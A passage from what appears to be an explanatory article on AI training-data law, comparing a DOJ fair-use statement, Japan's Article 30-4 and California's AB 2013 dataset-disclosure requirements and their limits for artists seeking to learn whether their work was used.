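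As Sag points out, the judge is free to ignore the statement. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* notes that the statement also leaves open how courts should treat pirated training data. Information about a developer's sources can therefore matter more in an American court than in a Japanese one, where Article 30-4 does not expressly require a lawful source.

California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that offer generative AI to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including:

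- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether they contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence.

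Unlike Japan's code, California's AB 2013 is binding, but it sets no penalty of its own and does not require developers to list domains or answer individual questions. If a developer disclosed that its data includes copyrighted pictures from the public web, an illustrator would still not know whether any were hers. She could seek the details through discovery if she sued in an American court.
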